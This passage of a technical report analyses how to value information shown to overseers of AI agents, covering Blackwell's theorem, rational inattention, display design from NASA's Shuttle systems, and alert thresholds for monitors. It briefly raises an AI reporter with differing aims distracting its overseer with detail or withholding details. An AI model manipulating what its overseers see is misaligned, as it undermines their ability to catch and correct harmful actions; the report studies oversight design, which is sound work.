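A report might also matter to a decision that nobody has thought of yet. Sneed proposed measuring informativeness against the most comprehensive decision problem a person faces at the time. We can extend this measure to foreseeable later decisions by giving each a probability. If one action in 10,000 leads to an investigation, and having a log of it would then save 500, logging is worth 0.05 per action. The company should keep the logs if storing each one costs less than that, even if they aren't worth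 reading today. The method doesn't work for decisions that nobody can foresee, which is one reason to measure bits as well.

### Facts that are worthless alone

A final objection is that a fact with no value by itself may be essential in combination with another. Suppose an agent sends files to a company's customers, and sending a file is harmful if it contains a different customer's data. This happens 1 time in 200, equally often for every customer. One field in the permission request names the customer whose data is in the file, and another names the recipient.

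Either name alone leaves the probability of harm at 0.5%, so it is worth nothing. Together, the names show whether the customers match, and are worth the full 0.495 per action. A designer who tested each field separately and removed any that had no value alone would remove both.

We can account for this by applying the definition of value to the whole set of facts. A fact's marginal value is the value of all the overseer's facts including that one, minus the value of the others alone. Once the overseer has seen the recipient's name, the marginal value of the other name is 0.495.

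Noisy reports can combine in the same way. In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. One flag alone gives a 6.5% probability of disease, but two together give 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag has any decision value by itself, but the pair can change the decision.

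Two weak alerts can also be valuable together if their errors are independent. The overseer should then hold an action only when both go off, which happens for about 91 actions in 1,000. The probability of harm in those cases is 1.4%, just above the threshold, and the pair is worth about 0.034 per action.

A report is less useful when it overlaps with what its reader already knows. Amin and colleagues point out that an AI system which reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to the expert's judgment, though it would help someone who can't read X-rays. Making the system more accurate won't help the expert much if it only gets better at detecting what the expert already sees.

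## When more bits mean better decisions, and when they do not

For some pairs of reports, we can tell which is better without knowing the overseer's payoffs. If a relay loses a quarter of a monitor's alerts at random, no overseer has reason to prefer the relayed alerts to the originals. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out exactly which pairs can be ranked this way.

### Blackwell's theorem

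A garbling of a report is a second report that someone could produce from the first by adding noise or merging messages, without looking at the state again. Blackwell's theorem says that one report is at least as good as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. This ranking is called the Blackwell order.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. An overseer with the original report can add the noise itself and then act as it would have on the garbling, so the original can't be worse. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses this as a third equivalent condition, that any strategy achievable with the garbling is also achievable with the original. The other half is harder to prove: if the second report is not a garbling of the first, the second is strictly better in at least one decision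 problem. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, credit Sherman and Stein with the proof for finitely many states and messages.

One report can be at least as useful as another even if the second wasn't derived from the first. Suppose two unrelated monitors each catch 80% of harmful actions, but the first raises false alarms on 5% of harmless actions and the second on 20%. We could imitate the second by ignoring a random 4% of the first one's alerts and adding an alert after a random 16% of its silences. The hit rate would be 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.8, and the false alarm rate would be 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.2. The first monitor is therefore at least as good for every overseer.

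By the data-processing inequality, a garbling never has more bits about the state than the original. A report that is higher in the Blackwell order therefore has at least as many bits as one below it. But a report can have more bits without being higher, because the order leaves many pairs unranked. Here are two such monitors, with the usual 0.5% prior probability of harm:

| | Sensitive monitor | Quiet monitor |
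|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 98% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Mutual information with harm (bits) | 0.0154 | 0.0214 |
| Value per action if allowing harm loses 100 | 0.386 | 0.296 |
| Value per action if allowing harm loses 10 | 0 | 0.026 |

The quiet monitor provides almost 40% more bits, but an overseer who loses 100 from each harmful action does better with the sensitive monitor, which lets through only 2% of harmful actions. If the loss is only 10, the chance of harm needed to justify holding an action rises to 10%. The overseer should then ignore an alert from the sensitive monitor, which means a 4.7% chance of harm, but an alert from the quiet monitor is still worth acting on because it means a 75% chance.

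### Twice the bits and no value

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with an even larger gap. We can illustrate this abstract example with a response team that has time for one repair. There is a 3/8 chance that nothing is wrong, a 3/8 chance that an agent has leaked a password, and a 1/4 chance that it has corrupted a file. The team can change the password or restore the file. It gets a payoff of 1 if the repair matches the fault and 0 otherwise. Without a report, the team should change the password, for an expected payoff of 3/8.

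The team can read one of two reports, X1 or X2. Each consists of a single message, 0 or 1, and both messages are equally likely. The posteriors are:

| Message | Nothing wrong | Leaked password | Corrupted file | Entropy left (bits) | Best repair | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Password | 1/2 |
| X1 = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | File | 1/2 |
| X2 = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.811 | Password | 1/4 |
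| X2 = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Either | 1/2 |

The team starts with 1.5613 bits of uncertainty. X1 leaves an average of 1.25 bits, so it provides about 0.311. X2 leaves an average of 0.9056, so it provides about 0.656, more than twice as much. (The paper prints 0.415 bits for the entropy after X2 = 0, but this is a slip. The correct figure is 3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4, or 0.811 bits. X2 has more bits either way.)

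With no report, the team's expected payoff is 3/8. X1 raises it to 1/2, so X1 is worth 1/8. With X2, the expected payoff is the average of 1/4 and 1/2, which is still 3/8. Changing the password is a best choice after either of X2's messages, so X2 can't improve the decision and its value is zero.

X2 mainly helps the team tell whether anything is wrong, which accounts for 0.549 of its 0.656 bits. But if nothing is wrong, both repairs have a payoff of 0, so it doesn't matter which one the team picks. Only the other 0.107 bits help tell the two faults apart. X1 provides 0.262 bits about which fault it is and 0.049 about whether anything is wrong.

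Rauh and colleagues point out that X2 need not be at least as good as X1, even though it provides more information. Each report provides 0.311 bits about whether the file is corrupted. That is all X1 provides, but X2 provides a further 0.344 bits about the state. If X2 consisted of X1 plus something extra, X1 would be a garbling of X2, and X2 would be at least as good. But no amount of noise or merging turns X2 into X1.

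Two reports can also provide the same number of bits but differ in value because their errors fall on different states. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) restates another of Rauh and colleagues' examples with its payoffs. Two states are equally likely, and the payoff is 2 for correctly identifying the first and 1 for correctly identifying the second. One report is always right about the first state and wrong a tenth of the time about the second, while the other report is the reverse. Both provide 0.758 bits, but the expected payoff is 1.45 with the first report and 1.40 with the second.

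A report may provide more bits than another at every prior and still not rank above it in the Blackwell order. Suppose one reviewer gives a certain and correct answer for 60% of actions and no answer for the rest, while a second always answers and is right 90% of the time. The first provides more bits at any prior. When half of all actions are harmful, for example, it provides 0.6 bits per action and the second provides 0.53. But an overseer who wants to classify as many of these actions correctly as possible should use the second, because with the first it has to guess on 40% of actions and gets only 80% right overall.

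### When bits and decision value are the same

There are decisions for which bits are exactly the right measure. The simplest is stating a probability under a logarithmic scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what happened, and it is proper if honesty maximises the expected pay. The logarithmic rule pays

score = log₂(probability stated for what happened)

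The score is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise. In the harmful-action example, an overseer with no report should state a 0.5% chance of harm. Its score is minus the surprisal of whatever happens, which averages -0.045. With reports from the original monitor (80% hits and 5% false alarms), the overseer's average score rises to about -0.032. The improvement is 0.0135, which is the monitor's mutual information with harm. The average improvement always equals the mutual information, because an honest forecaster's expected score is minus the entropy of its beliefs.

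The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that scientists face this kind of decision when they report what they have learned from data. He showed that, with more than two possibilities, the logarithmic rule is essentially the only smooth proper rule whose score depends only on the probability given to the possibility that occurred. The case for bits is therefore strongest when the overseer's job is to publish a probability and nobody knows how readers will use it.

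Bits also measure how fast a gambler can grow his money. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, credit John Kelly with first deriving entropy from a decision problem, in 1956. Kelly's gambler reinvests his winnings and wants the fastest long-run growth. Suppose half of the actions are harmful, and he can bet at even odds on whether each one is. With the first reviewer, he should bet everything when it answers and nothing when it doesn't. His money doubles on 60% of the actions, an average of 0.6 doublings per action. With the second reviewer, he should bet 80% of his money each time, because betting everything would eventually ruin him. His money is multiplied by 1.8 when the reviewer is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong, an average of 0.53 doublings per action.

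These growth rates equal the two reviewers' bits. The gambler should therefore prefer the first reviewer, even though an overseer who counts correct answers should prefer the second. The gambler's gains and losses multiply, which makes certainty very valuable to him. Most overseers' losses add up. Two leaks are about twice as bad as one, and a leak today doesn't usually reduce what is at stake tomorrow.

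The economists Antonio Cabrales, Olivier Gossner and Roberto Serrano extended this result in 2013 from one gambler to a whole class of investors. According to *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour*, each investor can choose any investment that would not make money on average under the prior, or can do nothing. The investors dislike risk, and their dislike of it relative to their wealth does not fall as they get richer. They will not accept any chance of ruin. One report ranks above another if, at every price and level of wealth where all these investors would refuse to buy the first, they would all refuse the second too. This ranking is the same as the ranking by bits.

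An investor with logarithmic utility represents the whole class. They would pay up to a fraction 1 − 2^(−bits) of their wealth for a report. If they could invest in the three states of Rauh and colleagues' example, they would pay up to 19% of their wealth for X1 and up to 37% for X2, which is worth nothing to the response team. The investor can use every distinction between states because there is an investment that pays off in each one, while the team has only two repairs to choose from.

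The ranking also depends on the prior, and Cabrales and colleagues proved that no single index can avoid this while agreeing with their investors. When 0.5% of actions are harmful, the quiet monitor provides more bits than the sensitive one, but on a test set where half the actions are harmful, the sensitive monitor provides 0.69 bits per action and the quiet one 0.39. Developers who compare monitors by their bits on a balanced test set could therefore choose the one that provides fewer bits in actual use. The Blackwell order doesn't have this problem, since it is the same for every prior.

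### Entropy is one measure among many

Frankel and Kamenica asked which measures of information have any basis in decisions. They call a measure valid if it equals the value of news in at least one decision problem. They proved that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- News that doesn't change the reader's beliefs contains no information.
- No piece of news contains a negative amount of information.
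- The expected total from two reports is the same whichever one the reader sees first.

The fall in entropy after a single message breaks the second condition. An alert from the original monitor leaves the overseer more uncertain than before, so it would contain a negative amount of information. The valid measure that goes with entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

information in a message = sum of [posterior × log₂(posterior ÷ prior)] over all states

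By this measure, the alert contains 0.193 bits and silence contains about 0.003. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.0135 bits, the same as the mutual information.

Another natural measure, how far the probability moves, breaks the third condition. Suppose the prior probability of harm is 50%. A report that reveals the truth moves the probability by 50 points. If the overseer first hears from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the probability moves by 40 points, and learning the truth afterwards moves it by another 18 on average. The total is 58 points, although the overseer ends up knowing the same thing. A reporter paid by the point would earn more by splitting up the news. Frankel and Kamenica showed that the valid measures are the only non-negative payments that never reward a reporter for delay.

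A measure of uncertainty is valid if it is zero when the state is certain and no report can increase it on average. Many measures meet these conditions, including entropy and the expected squared error of a stated probability, which is the basis of the quadratic, or Brier, scoring rule. The quiet monitor removes about eleven times as much uncertainty as the sensitive one when measured by squared error, and only 1.4 times as much when measured by entropy. But for the overseer who loses 100 from a harmful action, the sensitive monitor is 30% more valuable than the quiet one.

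Frankel and Kamenica also show where such differences come from. When there are only two states, every valid measure is a weighted sum of a report's values in simple decisions, each with two actions and its own threshold. They scale each decision so that the losses from its two possible mistakes add up to 1. The quadratic measure weights every threshold equally. Entropy weights a threshold *r* in proportion to 1 ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*)], so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Entropy also gives roughly the same total weight to the thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as to those between 1% and 10%.

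This makes entropy a reasonable choice for an overseer that worries about rare disasters and has little idea how rare they have to be before it should ignore them. But the weights grow so fast near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite, so they are not quite a probability distribution over future decisions. For the same reason, no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its measure of uncertainty.

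### Should an overseer maximise bits when its decisions are unknown?

Overseers often have to choose what to record before they know what they will need to decide, so they can't calculate the value of a report. One could argue that they should choose the report with the most bits, because they can still calculate bits, and a report that is better for every decision always has at least as many bits as the alternative.

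This argument assumes that the overseer knows nothing useful about its future decisions, which is rarely true. An overseer may not know exactly how bad a leak will be but may be sure it will be much worse than a short delay. The sensitive monitor is at least as good as the quiet one whenever the threshold is below about 1.9%. So if the overseer is confident that allowing a harmful action is at least 53 times as bad as holding one, it should choose the sensitive monitor, even though that monitor has fewer bits. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about medical classification, where the practical value of learning depends on the threshold for intervening. It recommends comparing systems across the relevant thresholds rather than on a single scale.

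A report that is better for every decision has at least as many bits. But we don't need to count bits to choose between two reports that the Blackwell order already ranks. We need help with unranked pairs, and the theorem guarantees that each report in such a pair is better for some decision. Counting bits can still rule things out. A report with fewer bits can't be higher in the order, a report with no bits has no value, and a monitor needs some minimum number of bits to reach a given accuracy.

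Even if the overseer has no idea what its threshold will be, that alone is not a reason to choose entropy. It should use the quadratic measure if it treats all thresholds between 0 and 1 as equally likely, but it will end up closer to entropy if it spreads them evenly over orders of magnitude. Both are assumptions about future decisions, so choosing bits still requires one.

The overseer also has to decide what the bits are about. In the response team's case, X2 scores well because the list of states distinguishes "nothing wrong" from a leaked password, a distinction that doesn't affect which repair is better. An overseer that doesn't know its future decisions may not know which distinctions will matter. If it therefore includes every detail in the state, the report with the most bits may be the one that covers the details that vary most, such as which library the agent used.

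We have also assumed that whoever receives the report makes the best use of it. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study cases where someone else acts on the data by a fixed rule. Suppose a company holds any action with at least a 0.6% chance of harm, although the best threshold is 1%. The weak alert from the previous section raises the chance of harm to 0.83%, so the company holds an action whenever the alert sounds. Its losses rise from 500 to 551 per 1,000 actions, as did those of the overseer that believed the vendor. The weak alert ranks above having no report in the Blackwell order, but it makes this company worse off.

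Iqbal and Rainforth prove exactly when this can happen, for rules that depend only on the posterior. We plot the expected loss under the rule against the probability of harm. More information is safe for every pair of ranked reports if and only if this curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never goes above it. With the best threshold, the loss rises steadily to 1 as the probability reaches 1%, then stays flat, so the curve is concave. Under the company's policy, the loss rises to 0.6, then jumps to 1 when the probability reaches 0.6%, so the curve is not concave. For a designer who doesn't know which rule readers will follow, Iqbal and Rainforth suggest minimising either the average loss over the plausible rules or the loss under the worst of them.

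### Comparing reports across every decision

An overseer can compare two reports at each threshold instead of adopting entropy's weights. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when there are two states. The method uses the fact that any decision problem can be rewritten as a proper scoring rule. In the harmful-action example, we ask someone for the probability of harm, take the best action for that probability, and score them by the result. They get -1 if they state more than 1%. Otherwise, they get 0 if the action is safe and -100 if it is harmful. Lying can't raise their expected score, because we already take the best action for the probability they state, so the rule is proper.

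There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, but with two states we can build all of them from rules with a single threshold. If one report does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is higher in the Blackwell order, and the overseer can choose it without knowing the payoffs. Guo and colleagues use this test to check whether one AI model's advantage in reading chest X-rays depends on the choice of payoffs. If the two reports' values cross, as those of the sensitive and quiet monitors do at 1.9%, the overseer needs to decide which side of the crossing its own threshold is on. A designer can then ask whether harm is more than about 50 times as bad as a delay, which is far easier to answer than what the exact payoffs are.

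This shortcut doesn't work when there are three or more states. Bertschinger and Rauh show that one report can then be at least as good as another in every decision between two actions and still be worse in some decision among three actions. To settle the order, one has to check directly whether one report is a garbling of the other. Rauh and colleagues note that when the set of messages is finite, a computer can do this fairly easily by solving a linear program.

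When neither report is higher in the Blackwell order, an overseer can look at how much it could lose by choosing the wrong one. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) define the informativeness gap as the largest advantage in expected payoff that one predictor has over a second, across all decisions in which no action's payoff varies by more than 1 between outcomes. If both predictors' probabilities are accurate, the gap is zero exactly when the second predictor is at least as high in the Blackwell order.

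By this measure, the quiet monitor's largest advantage over the sensitive one is about 0.0056, compared with about 0.0034 for the sensitive monitor's largest advantage. So an overseer that doesn't know its threshold and wants to limit its worst possible regret should choose the quiet monitor. The quiet monitor also provides more bits, so here the worst-case method supports the argument for maximising bits. But its largest advantage occurs at a threshold of 4.7%, almost five times the threshold in the harmful-action example, and an overseer that can rule out thresholds that high need not guard against them.

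The overseer could also use both monitors. The pair is at least as high in the Blackwell order as either one alone, because throwing away one monitor's messages is a garbling. If reading took no time or effort and overseers made no mistakes, a designer who couldn't rank two reports would never need to choose between them.

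## Attention: when telling the overseer more makes decisions worse

Reading takes time and effort, so an extra report can make an overseer's decisions worse. In a 1971 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of its readers. He compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce.

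Simon argued that most of the burden of information falls on its readers. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The imbalance is greater with an AI agent, which can write a log in minutes that takes a person days to read.

He also argued that a new computer or department that handles information reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An AI reviewer meets this condition if it reads a million-word log and gives the overseer one page, but not if it adds a page of comments to a log that the overseer still has to read.

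### What reading costs and what it is worth

The economist Christopher Sims turned this idea into a mathematical theory called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treats a person as a communication channel with a limited capacity in Shannon's sense. The person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a fixed number of bits. Many later models replace the fixed limit with a price per bit. In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, the reader chooses what to take in so as to maximise

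expected payoff of the decision − price per bit × mutual information between the state and the action

So bits measure what reading costs, while payoffs measure what it is worth.

Suppose the log in the harmful-action example settles whether an action is harmful, and each bit the overseer takes in costs it 10. These are the results per action:

| How closely the overseer reads | Bits taken in | Improvement in the decision | Cost of reading | Net value |
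|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As closely as is worthwhile | 0.018 | 0.420 | 0.183 | 0.237 |
| Until it is certain | 0.045 | 0.495 | 0.454 | 0.041 |

In the middle row, the overseer catches 98.7% of harmful actions and holds 6.9% of safe ones. Certainty would improve its decisions slightly more but would require more than twice as much reading.

Maćkowiak and colleagues note that a rationally inattentive reader never uses attention to distinguish between two messages that lead to the same action. Such an overseer would ignore which library the agent used. Maćkowiak and colleagues also say the theory explains when people prepare too little for rare events. If each bit our overseer takes in lowers its payoff by 10, it should stop reading and allow everything when fewer than about 1 in 14,000 actions are harmful. That policy is the best one given its payoffs, but it means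 no one checks the harmful actions that do occur.

The formula counts only the effort of taking in information and treats skipping a step as effortless. This assumes that the reader can tell which lines of a log matter before reading them. For a person with a very long log, finding the decisive line may take most of the effort.

### When a well-meaning reporter should withhold something

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies whether a reporter who cares about the reader's decision, but not the reader's effort, should ever withhold information from an inattentive reader. Ignoring the reader's effort is reasonable when other people bear most of the harm from a bad decision. For example, a user who checks an agent's request spends their own time, but customers suffer if data leaks. If the reporter gave the reader's effort as much weight as the reader does, it should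 disclose everything, because the reader would already be making the best trade-off between effort and decision quality.

If there are only two possible states, such as harmful and safe, the overseer has only one distinction to learn, and full disclosure is best whatever the payoffs. With three or more states, the overseer chooses which distinctions to study as well as how closely to study them, and withholding some information sometimes leads to better decisions.

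*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) solves an example with three states, which we can recast as a decision about an agent's spending limit. The right change to the limit is equally likely to be -1, 0 or +1 (in thousands of dollars). The loss from a wrong change is the square of the error. The overseer also counts its effort as a loss, equal to 0.8 times the sum of the squared changes in its probabilities.

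If the reporter discloses everything, the overseer reads just enough to rule out either a cut or a rise. When it has ruled out a cut, there is a one-third chance that no change is needed and a two-thirds chance that the limit should go up by 1. Reading on to find out which isn't worth the effort to the overseer, so it raises the limit by 2/3. The average squared error is 0.222.

Now suppose the reporter says "no change" in about 21% of the cases where a change is needed, and the overseer knows this policy. The overseer now finds it worthwhile to take in every report in full, and the average squared error falls to 0.138.

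This works because, in the model, the overseer distinguishes two reports only if the actions they lead to differ by at least the distance between the beliefs, scaled by how burdensome effort is. "No change" and "raise by 1" lead to actions that differ by 1. With full disclosure, the scaled distance between the beliefs is 1.26, so the overseer doesn't distinguish the two reports. The policy makes "no change" vaguer, which shrinks the scaled distance to exactly 1.

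The overseer itself is worse off. Its average loss, including effort, rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The mistakes that remain are also larger, because the limit should have moved by 1 in 29% of the cases reported as "no change".

The best policy also depends on how burdensome effort is. If we replace the 0.8 with anything below 0.5, the reporter should disclose everything. Above about 0.86, it should reverse the policy described here and report every "no change" case as a cut or a rise. Above 2, nothing it discloses will get the overseer to read. A reporter that misjudges the overseer's patience could therefore withhold information for no benefit.

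Courts face a similar problem when a judge decides which evidence jurors may see and the jurors decide how much of it to examine. Lipnowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Lester, Persico and Visschers, who found examples in which excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

The result for two states assumes that the reader can skim to any degree. If the reader must read a log in full or not at all, withholding information can improve decisions even when there is only one issue. Suppose the overseer loses 0.2 for each log it reads, and it also gets alerts at no loss from the original monitor, which catches 80% of harmful actions. The overseer's best policy is to read a log only after an alert. Per 1,000 actions, it then loses about 11 from reading and 104 from its decisions, mostly because of the one harmful action that the monitor misses. Without the alerts, its best policy would be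 to read all 1,000 logs, which would lose it 200 from reading but only 5 from its decisions. The alerts reduce the overseer's total loss by 90, but with them it misses a harmful action that it would otherwise have caught.

All these examples depend on the reader choosing how much to read. Bloedel and Segal (2019) point out in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that full disclosure is always best for a well-meaning reporter if the reader has a fixed budget of bits. The reader can ignore whatever it doesn't need, and since it wants the same thing as the reporter, it will use its budget on what matters most. An analyst who spends a whole shift reading logs has something close to a fixed budget, but a user can click "approve" at any moment, so there is a stronger case for simplifying what the user sees.

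### Withholding detail about the extreme cases

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, ask what a well-meaning reporter should withhold when the reader has two possible actions. The state is how much better one action is than the other. The reader's effort is again proportional to the number of bits processed, but it goes into deciphering the reporter's message rather than learning about the state, as in Lipnowski and colleagues' model. A needlessly complicated message therefore takes more effort to decipher, even if it reveals no more about the state.

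They find that the reporter should fully reveal low-stakes states, where the reader's choice matters little, but merge medium- and high-stakes states so that the reader can't tell them apart. Merging them makes the reader pay more attention in medium-stakes cases, since the stakes might be high. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the reporter gives a definitive recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the reader work it out.

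Applied to AI agents, this result means the overseer would get full details about borderline actions but only "hold this action" for dangerous ones. It wouldn't know whether it had stopped a minor leak or an attempt to disable a power grid. In the model this does no harm, because holding is the right response to both and no other action is available. But a real overseer that had just stopped an attack on a power grid would also want to shut down other copies of the agent, revoke its passwords and warn the grid's operator. It would need the details the reporter left out to decide on these steps. The model assumes that the list of possible actions is complete, which is least likely in an extreme case.

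The policy also requires the overseer to trust the reporter most when the stakes are highest, and the reporter may be the AI system itself. Bloedel and Segal find that a reporter whose aims differ from the reader's may instead distract the reader with detail, a tactic this report discusses later.

Even a well-meaning reporter that can't commit to a policy in advance is tempted to exaggerate in each case to get the reader's attention, and the reader learns to discount what it says. According to the 2019 presentation, such a reporter can at most convey which of the two actions is better. A fixed rule in a program's code can serve as a commitment if the overseer can check it, but an AI system that writes each summary from scratch has made no such commitment.

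### The Space Shuttle displays

Horvitz and Barry considered a simpler problem, that a situation can get worse while someone is reading about it. When a Shuttle engine had a propellant failure during a burn, the probability of an explosion rose as the burn continued. They asked an expert to estimate this probability over time and incorporated the estimates into the payoffs. They also cited experiments that found people can consider only five to nine "chunks" of information at once, and only two concepts when surrounded by distractions.

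The computer that controls the display already has all the sensor readings, so it only has to decide which ones to show. Horvitz and Barry proposed three measures for this choice. The first is the expected value of revealed information:

value of revealed information = expected payoff of the action an expert would choose with the extra data − expected payoff of the action the expert would choose without them

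The computer calculates both payoffs from all its data, including data the expert can't see, so the value can be negative even if reading takes no time. Suppose a gauge shows dangerously low pressure, but its recent readings form a regular wave, which indicates a broken sensor. If the display shows the low reading without the wave, an expert may shut down a healthy engine. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the average over all the messages a report might contain. Here the computer is evaluating one particular message, which its other data indicate is misleading.

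The second measure, the net expected value of revealed information, also counts the time it takes to read the data. It compares the best action after a longer delay with the best action after a shorter one.

The third measure, the expected value of displayed information, drops the assumption that the reader is an expert. It weights the payoff of each action by the probability that the actual operator will take it after seeing a given display. It also allows for delay.

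In an example with invented numbers, an engine develops a fault during a burn, and the engineer can halt the burn or redirect fuel to another engine. Halting loses 20. Redirecting loses nothing if the fault is in a valve, but 50 if it is in a fuel line that the engines share. From the main display alone, the engineer would consider the two faults equally likely. Redirecting would then have an expected loss of 25, so the engineer would halt. An extra panel shows pressure trends that lower the probability of a shared-line fault to 10%. This reduces the expected loss from redirecting to 5, so the value of revealing the panel is 20 − 5 = 15.

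But the panel takes ten seconds to read, and each second before the engineer acts adds 2 to the expected loss. The delay therefore adds 20, so the panel's net value is -5. The display should leave the panel out, even though the engineer would make a better choice with it.

If a designer simplified the panel so that it took only five seconds to read, the delay would subtract 10 and the net value would be +5. A trainee might still do better without the panel. Suppose a trainee who sees it redirects the fuel only 60% of the time and otherwise halts the burn. The average gain from a better choice is then 0.6 × 15 = 9. Subtracting 10 for the delay gives an expected value of -1 for showing this trainee the panel.

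Finding the best display in this way requires a lot of computation, because 20 panels can be shown in over a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggested assessing one item at a time or looking only a few steps ahead. Assessing one item at a time would miss the value of facts that are useful only in combination, such as the two customer names in the earlier example.

### What NASA used

Vista-II, the version that went into service in 1993, used none of the three measures to rank faults and actions. An earlier laboratory prototype could also expand the panel for a suspect engine into a more detailed one while keeping every panel in its usual place, so that engineers knew where to look.

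By 1995, Horvitz and Barry had used the first measure only in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III. The prototype used colour to highlight the readings that mattered most to the decision, without hiding anything. They were still exploring whether the measure could control when extra panels appeared or expanded, and they expected NASA to certify the new version within a year. They said experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but did not report whether the highlighting improved anyone's decisions.

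They thought the third measure would be most useful for training, since only experts made decisions during real missions. It also takes far more work, because someone has to model what the operator believes and does. Expert trainers built the models of trainees' beliefs by removing from the full model of the engine the distinctions a trainee wouldn't know. Predicting what trainees would do with those beliefs was harder, because the designers couldn't assume that trainees would choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

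### Who decides what the overseer sees?

Anyone who filters information for an overseer has to know the overseer's payoffs, and mistakes about them can be hard to notice. Suppose the display's designer thought that halting the burn would lose 30, when it really loses 20. The computer would predict that the engineer will redirect the fuel with or without the extra panel, so it would assign the panel no value and hide even the simplified version. The engineer, who knows that halting loses 20, would halt the burn and miss the better option.

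A company that filters reports about its own AI agents could make the same mistake out of self-interest. If it bears only a tenth of the loss from a harmful action, as in the earlier example, a filter based on the company's payoffs would hide the improved monitor's alerts.

The filter can also be wrong about the state. If its model omits a kind of fault, it assigns no value to readings that would reveal that fault. Horvitz and Barry recognised this problem and wanted future systems to estimate how reliable their own diagnoses were.

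As a partial remedy, they suggested showing a short display by default and letting the operator easily ask for anything else. The display would contain the smallest set of data that leads an expert to the action the computer considers best. In the invoice case, the user would see the short statement and could open the log with one click. The default takes little attention to read, and a user who distrusts it can check the log.

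Data chosen this way will tend to support the computer's recommendation, so the operator may see no reason to disagree when the computer is wrong. People also ask for more information only if something makes them suspicious. A request to send "report.csv" to an approved auditor gives the user little reason to open the log. A short display could list what it leaves out, such as "source of the attached rows", so the user at least knows what to ask for.

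The overseer also needs time to read what it asks for. Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, because a listener often finds the flaw in an argument only the next day. An overseer can follow the same rule by holding an action while it reads the log, which means a loss of 1 in our example. An engineer may not have time for this during a burn, so the designers have to get the default display right in advance.

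## What an alert is worth: base rates, thresholds and false alarms

An alert either sounds or doesn't, so it carries at most one bit and takes almost no time to read. The difficult choice is how suspicious an action has to look before the alert sounds, which a designer must decide in advance.

### Signal detection theory

Engineers and psychologists analyse this choice with signal detection theory. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning before deciding whether to cycle or drive. Some wet days and some dry days begin with the same sky, so the commuter will sometimes be wrong, however carefully they look. They can only choose how bad the sky must look before they take the car.

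Suppose a monitor gives every proposed action a suspicion score. Harmful actions tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. The designer sets a threshold, and any action that scores above it triggers an alert. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so catching more harmful actions with the same monitor means accepting more false alarms.

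The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from an alert that never sounds to one that always does. A better monitor has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves a monitor to another point on the same curve.

To choose a point, Lynn and colleagues average the payoffs of the four possible outcomes:

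expected payoff = base rate × (hit rate × payoff of a hit + miss rate × payoff of a miss) + (1 − base rate) × (false alarm rate × payoff of a false alarm + correct silence rate × payoff of a correct silence)

The base rate is the prior probability of the dangerous state. In the commuter's case, rain and dry weather are equally likely and the two mistakes are equally bad, so the best threshold is halfway between a typical wet sky and a typical dry one. For an overseer, harm is rare, which favours a stricter threshold, but missing it is much worse than a false alarm, which favours a looser one.

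### The arithmetic of rare events

When danger is rare, most alerts are false even if the detector is good. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this point about warnings for drivers. Engineers could already build sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so uncommon that only a small proportion of the warnings would be true.

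Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of harm after an alert = odds of harm before × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

With one harmful action in 200, the odds of harm before an alert are 1 to 199. For half of the alerts to be true, the hit rate must be 199 times the false alarm rate. For a danger that occurs once in a million cases, the ratio must be about a million.

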